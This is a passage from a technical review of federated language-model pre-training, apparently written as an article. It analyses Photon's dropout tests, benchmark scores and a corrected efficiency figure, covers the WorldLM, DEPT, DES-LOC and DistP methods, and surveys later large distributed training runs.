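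The same paper reports that averaging the clients' models starts to help sooner when the models are larger. Early in training, replacing a client's model with the average makes it worse at predicting that client's text, but later the replacement makes it better. The 1.3-billion-parameter model got past the early phase in 4 rounds, while the 75-million-parameter model took more than 20. The first version of the paper lists a server learning rate of 0.7 for the larger model and 0.1 for the smaller, which could account for part of the difference. But Charles and colleagues tuned the settings separately at each size and also found that larger models did better, with the loss penalty for eight workers falling from 3.9 percent at 35 million parameters to 1.1 percent at 2.4 billion. That makes the finding fairly convincing.

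### Clients that drop out

In standard data-parallel training, the failure of one GPU can force the whole group to restart. Sani and colleagues tested how Photon handles dropouts by training the 125-million-parameter model with eight clients and removing none, one, four or seven of them in every round. Training failed only when seven dropped out. The other runs converged, and those with more dropouts ended with slightly better perplexity for the same total amount of text. They also took longer, because a run with half its clients missing needs twice as many rounds to process the same text.

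The failure with one remaining client fits what the group had seen in centralized training, where small batches at the full learning rate diverged. With only one client, there are no other updates to average, so the run becomes centralized small-batch training at that same learning rate.

The dropout test used rounds of only 32 steps, which take about 16 seconds at the group's usual speed for this model. In the 7-billion-parameter run, by contrast, a client that fails near the end of a round without a recent checkpoint loses up to four hours of work. The group repeated the test with what it calls non-uniform data, but it gave every client the same mix (70 percent educational web pages, plus synthetic text, code and mathematics), so the repeat adds little evidence about clients whose data really differ.

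### Benchmark scores

Perplexity on web text does not directly measure what a model can do, so the group also ran its three large models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest scored highest on 11 of the 13 tests in the paper's tables, though the count in its text is 10 of 14. Some gains with size were clear, such as those on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Scores there rose from 34.9 percent at 1.3 billion parameters to 45.5 and 52.4 percent for the two larger models. Guessing would score 25 percent.

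The models did poorly on harder tests. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, barely better than chance. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, it scored 53.0 percent, worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter model's 61.2. Low scores are unsurprising for a model trained on 88 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and Sani and colleagues note that the corpus was not chosen for such tests. More importantly, the tables compare Photon models only with one another, so they do not show whether the federated models were more capable than their centralized counterparts, as one would expect from the perplexities.

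### A correction to the efficiency figures

After publication, the group corrected the model FLOPs utilization column of its timing table. This metric is the share of a processor's theoretical maximum speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, so it cannot exceed 100 percent, but the paper had given 112 percent for the 1.3-billion-parameter Photon run. The logging software had divided the measured speed by the maximum of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, although the runs used H100s, which are about three times faster. The corrected figure is 35 percent for Photon, compared with 25 percent for the baseline. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures are 7.1 percent for Photon and 10.5 percent for the baseline.

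Sani and colleagues state that the correction leaves the perplexities and times unchanged, but the new utilization figure for the 7-billion-parameter model, 7.1 percent, is hard to reconcile with those times. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, an H100 at 7.1 percent of its maximum processes about 1,700 tokens per second. The 95.5 hours of computing imply about 8,400, or a utilization of roughly 35 percent. The two figures cannot describe the same run, and the group says that it could not always identify which federated run an original utilization figure came from. If the low figure is right, computing would take about five times longer than the paper reports. Slowing the computing in both methods by that factor gives about 350 hours for the baseline and 480 for Photon at 10 gigabits per second, which would reverse Photon's reported 35 percent advantage. The higher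 speed is normal for this hardware, so the error is more likely in the utilization figure, but confirming this would require the original logs.

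## Methods for differing data, optimizer states and larger models

Plain averaging gives every site the same model and vocabulary, and in Photon's large runs the optimizer restarts each round. The Cambridge group developed WorldLM for sites that differ in language, subject or legal obligations; DEPT for sites that need different vocabularies; and DES-LOC for handling optimizer states. The largest model tested with each method had between 250 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than Photon's 7 billion.

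### WorldLM: federations within federations

A hospital in France and a publisher in the United States work under different privacy rules and hold very different text. *Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such organizations form separate federations, each with its own rules, and connect them in a tree. European members could then add noise to their updates to protect privacy, while members elsewhere avoid its drawbacks.

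Each node of the tree has a model in two parts. All nodes share the backbone, which contains most of the parameters. The last one to three transformer blocks (the layers stacked to form the model) are "key layers", which each node adapts to its own text. A round goes down the tree and back up:

1. A node takes over its parent's backbone. It mixes its own key layers with its parent's, giving more weight to layers that resemble its own.
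2. It trains the model on its own text and passes it to its children, which do the same.
3. When the children return their models, the node averages the backbone updates in the usual way and combines the key layers by similarity.
4. Key layers that fit poorly with their siblings travel up the tree, and an aggregator there forwards them to the sub-federation they resemble most.

For the English tests, the group built a tree from The Pile with web text (Common Crawl and Wikipedia) on one branch and medical text (PubMed abstracts and full papers) on the other. A multilingual tree had French and Italian on one branch and Bulgarian and Ukrainian on the other. The table gives average perplexity on the participants' own test text.

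| Text and model size | WorldLM | Standard federated learning | Each site alone | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 75 million | 73.8 | 107.3 | 40.7 | 85.8 |
| The Pile, 125 million | 48.3 | 53.9 | 24.8 | 29.6 |
| Four languages, 250 million | 80.5 | 153.3 | 45.5 | 72.2 |
| C4 in equal shares, 75 million | 167.3 | 145.3 | not tested | 67.0 |

WorldLM beat standard federated learning wherever the sites' data differed and lost on C4, where the data did not differ. But sites that trained alone did far better than with either method. Iacob and colleagues answer that these local models overfit and would do badly on other text, and the Bulgarian and Ukrainian models did start to get worse near the end of training. Still, an organization that only wanted to predict its own kind of text had no reason to join. WorldLM probably did worse than local training partly because the three levels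 of its tree take turns, so a site at the bottom trains on its own text for only about a third of the steps.

The federated baseline was also weak. Its perplexity on evenly divided C4 was more than twice the centralized figure, whereas Photon later came close to centralized results on similar data. The server learning rate was 0.2, with momentum that takes about ten rounds to build up, but the runs lasted only 12 to 21 rounds. WorldLM used the same settings for its backbone, but they don't apply to its key layers, which may account for some of its lead.

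The group also tested WorldLM with differential-privacy noise added to the updates from the Common Crawl and Wikipedia sites. WorldLM's perplexity on the 75-million-parameter model rose from 73.8 to 101.8, while that of standard federated learning rose from 107.3 to 724.6, which makes the model useless. Adding the noise to the two medical sites' updates instead had almost the same effect. In WorldLM, the other members' key layers can give little weight to the noisy ones, whereas standard federated learning mixes all the noise into a single shared model.

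However, WorldLM depends on grouping similar data together. When the researchers swapped Wikipedia and the PubMed abstracts between branches, so that each branch held both web and medical text, perplexity rose to 140.1, worse than standard federated learning. Most of the damage was at the root, whose key layers had to reconcile conflicting updates. This is a serious problem for a system meant to follow legal boundaries, because hospitals and publishers in the same jurisdiction write about different things.

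### DEPT: a vocabulary for each site

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model keeps an embedding, a list of numbers, for every token. A vocabulary that covers many languages is large and still serves the rarer languages badly. In one multilingual model, the embeddings for 250,112 tokens took up 192 million of the 278 million parameters.

Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2024), in *DEPT*, a paper presented at ICLR 2025, separate these embeddings from the rest of the model, the transformer body. They tested three degrees of separation:

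- GLOB averages both the body and the embeddings, like ordinary federated averaging.
- TRIM gives each site only the embeddings for tokens that occur in its text. The aggregator averages each token's embedding over the sites that use it.
- SPEC leaves the embeddings at each site permanently and averages only the body. In a version called SPEC-OPT, every site also has its own tokenizer, so the sites never need to agree on a vocabulary.

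The largest model tested was multilingual and would have had 1.71 billion parameters with a shared vocabulary. SPEC-OPT gave each site a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which cut the model in memory by 24 percent, to 1.3 billion parameters. It also reduced communication by a factor of 714 compared with synchronizing at every step. Taking 500 local steps between synchronizations accounts for a factor of 500, and leaving out the embeddings accounts for a further factor of 1.4. That further factor is 3.3 in the 278-million-parameter model, where embeddings make up more of the total.

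SPEC training produces a shared body but no embeddings that work for everyone. The group therefore attached new, randomly initialized embeddings and continued training on non-private text for another 15 to 19 percent of the total steps. To compare the bodies fairly, it also discarded the conventionally trained models' embeddings and gave those models the same extra training. On The Pile, SPEC-OPT then reached an average perplexity of 31.2, against 36.9 for the best baseline. The average covers the 16 sources used in training and a collection of Ubuntu chat logs that the models had not seen. On eight languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Latin, GLOB did best with 45.4, against 54.9 for the best baseline.

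Separating the embeddings explains little of this gain, because GLOB, which shares them, scored 31.6 on The Pile. Local training followed by averaging seems to be enough to produce a more adaptable body. As with Photon, the models compared may also have trained on different amounts of text, even though they took the same number of steps.

Discarding embeddings also worsens results. When the conventionally trained models kept their embeddings during the extra training, the best one reached 22.3 on The Pile, and GLOB with its own embeddings reached 21.1. SPEC-OPT's 31.2 is 40 percent above the conventional result. A longer final stage might narrow the gap, but on this evidence SPEC makes sense mainly for sites that cannot share a vocabulary, and GLOB is better for the rest.

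### DES-LOC: sending optimizer states less often

Photon's clients avoid sending AdamW's two running averages by restarting them each round. Iacob, Sani and colleagues criticize this practice in *DES-LOC* (2025, later presented at ICLR 2026) because it can make the loss jump, and they cite the group's own Photon papers as examples. Clients could instead keep their averages between rounds, but small local batches make them noisy, and a client that joins later has none. Ziheng Cheng and Margalit Glasgow's Local Adam averages the optimizer states across clients along with the parameters. It has a convergence proof, but it triples the traffic.

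DES-LOC averages all three, each at its own interval. How often an optimizer state needs averaging depends on how quickly it changes. AdamW updates its average of squared gradients, v, with the current gradient g by the rule

v_t = β v_(t−1) + (1 − β) g_t²

so an old gradient loses half its weight after ln 0.5 / ln β steps. That is 13.5 steps for β = 0.95, 693 for 0.999 and 6,931 for 0.9999. If v barely changes in a few hundred steps, the clients' versions stay similar and rarely need averaging.

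Take a model of 1.7 billion parameters, or 6.8 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The group averaged the parameters every 256 steps, the average of gradients every 768 and the average of squared gradients every 1,536. Over 1,536 steps, each worker sends this much, ignoring the overhead of the averaging method:

| Method | Parameters | Optimizer states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES-LOC | 6 times | 2 + 1 times | 61 GB |
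| Local Adam | 6 times | 6 + 6 times | 122 GB |
| Photon with resets | 6 times | never | 41 GB |
| Standard training | 1,536 gradients | never | 10,445 GB |

DES-LOC thus halves Local Adam's traffic and sends about 170 times less data than standard training, the two savings the paper reports. But it sends 50 percent more than Photon does with its resets.

In tests with a 135-million-parameter model, DES-LOC matched Local Adam's perplexity. Both also remained stable when the group doubled the number of workers partway through, whereas methods that reset the optimizer states or kept them local did worse. The group then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens. The two methods that synchronize infrequently did slightly worse than standard training, averaging 51.6 percent (DES-LOC) and 51.8 percent (Local Adam) on four benchmarks, compared with 53.8 percent. All three used the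 same amount of text, whereas Photon and its baselines used different amounts.

There is little reason to average the gradients' running average, or momentum, across workers. With β = 0.95, about two millionths of its starting value remains after 256 steps, and in the experiments, how often it was averaged mattered only when the parameters were averaged every 16 steps. According to the group's theory, SGD with momentum would converge even if workers never averaged the momentum. The main error term shrinks as 1/√T over T steps, whatever the averaging intervals, and the parameter interval K affects only a term that grows as K² but shrinks as 1/T.

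The proof for Adam assumes that all workers draw data from the same distribution, which is often impossible in a federation. The savings persisted in an experiment where workers sampled different parts of the corpus, but the proof does not cover that case.

### DistP: reusing settings from small models

Each of these methods adds settings to tune, and tuning a large model takes a lot of compute. *DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same group, gives rules for choosing settings on a small model and transferring them to a larger one. The researchers tuned a 29-million-parameter model and applied the result to one with 823 million parameters. The larger model's loss was 8.1 percent lower than with learning rates from the formula that Charles and colleagues had fitted for DiLoCo. DistP has some advantage in this comparison because such formulas may need refitting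 for a new set-up, as the authors acknowledge.

The paper cites Photon but does not test its combination of small batches and a high learning rate. At the largest size, plain averaging did about as well as Nesterov momentum, with mean benchmark accuracies of 44.9 and 45.2 percent, which supports Photon's default. But the best learning rate grew with the square root of a worker's batch size. By that rule, a client that cuts its batch from 256 sequences to 32 should lower its learning rate by a factor of 2.8, whereas Photon leaves it unchanged. These experiments used mostly 32 local steps, so the rule may not hold for rounds of several hundred steps.

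### The 13-billion-parameter run

In May 2025 Sani and colleagues announced that they were training a 13-billion-parameter model, nearly twice the size of Photon's largest but well short of the 30 billion once forecast for 2024. Four clients shared a global batch of about 2 million tokens, drawn from web text, code, mathematics and synthetic text. The clients synchronized their optimizer states, as in Local Adam. ADOPT, a variant designed to converge for any β, replaced AdamW. With β at 0.9999, resetting the optimizer states would have discarded thousands of steps of history, so synchronizing them was worth the extra traffic.

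On links of about 3 gigabits per second, the federation processed more than twice as many samples per second as standard training. Perplexity dropped each time the aggregator averaged the models, whereas earlier methods often caused a temporary spike. The published curve covers only the first 16 rounds. If each round had 500 steps, as in the earlier billion-parameter runs, that would be about 17 billion tokens, compared with the 260 billion usually recommended for a model of this size. The announcement also claims that the model reached lower perplexity than its centralized counterpart, but it gives comparison figures only for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

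The group promised to release the complete recipe and benchmark results as training progressed. In September 2026 Flower Labs still had no 13-billion-parameter model on its research page. It is unclear whether the run finished.

### Collective-1, Lizzy and Endeavor

Flower Labs had another chance to train on private data through Vana, a network where people pool personal data and share the earnings. In March 2025 the two announced Collective-1, a model its users would own. Raymond's *Vana announces first Collective Owned AI model* relayed a post by Vana's founder, Anna Kazlauskas, describing a 7-billion-parameter model using private data from over a million users. Flower Labs' *Using Vana and Flower Together* (2025) proposed making each data pool a client, preferably running the aggregator inside protected hardware, and paying contributors when training ended.

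This would have been a test on private data, which Photon never had. But Vana's blog lists no release of Collective-1 up to October 2026, and Vana now presents its network mainly as a way to move personal data between apps. The partners may have trained a model without releasing it.

Flower Labs has since released other models, including Lizzy 7B, an open-weight model for British users, in April 2026. According to the launch post, Flower Labs' *Lizzy-7B*, the model "leverages knowledge" from the company's research on distributed training. In the same post, the company thanks Hugging Face, Arcee and the Allen Institute's Olmo team for contributions "on which we have built", which could include anything from training code to a finished base model. Flower Labs' *Lizzy Training and Evaluation* lists pre-training on public text followed by three stages of refinement, but doesn't mention clients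 or federated rounds. Lizzy scores 67.9 percent on MMLU, compared with 26.3 percent for Photon's 7-billion-parameter model, but these documents don't establish whether federated pre-training contributed to the difference.

Flower Labs launched Endeavor 1.0 about four months after Lizzy. It presents the model as competitive with leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic but does not give its size. The company built Endeavor on unnamed open-weight models through further pre-training, later refinement and "model integration". The launch post describes decentralized evaluation, in which organizations run tasks in their own environments and return only sanitized results, but it does not describe the pre-training as federated.

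### Larger runs by other groups

Training Photon's 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.7 × 10^21 operations by the usual estimate. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, took 16 times as many. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join without approval. The paper lists a 40-billion-parameter run, Psyche Consilience, as still in progress. The Covenant model's benchmark scores were competitive with those of centrally trained models of similar size, but the models differed in data and training length, so the comparison is rough.

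Google has continued to develop DiLoCo. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), clusters train independently and a central synchronizer merges their parameters without making them wait for one another. Model quality stayed comparable to that of standard training even when the researchers caused continual hardware failures.

Photon requires every site to hold the whole model, whereas *Agora* (2026) gives each participant only one stage of it. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of public web text. The run used about seven times as much computation as Photon's largest, and the resulting model came close to a centralized reference model. The network achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized H100 cluster.

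The Cambridge group's own answer is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) stores only some of the experts at each site. Tokens skip any expert stored elsewhere, so sites exchange parameters between rounds but never intermediate results. If experts make up 60 percent of a model and each one is stored at two of four sites, every site holds and sends 30 percent less than with a full copy. In the group's experiments, FoMoE reduced communication by up to a factor of 1.42 compared with efficient full-copy methods, without worsening perplexity.

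All workers in those experiments had identical hardware and the same mix of text. Training across sites with different text would be a harder test, because an expert learns only from the sites that store it. The paper's figures for models at the 100-billion-parameter scale come from calculations of memory, traffic and computing time, since the group has not trained a FoMoE model that large.
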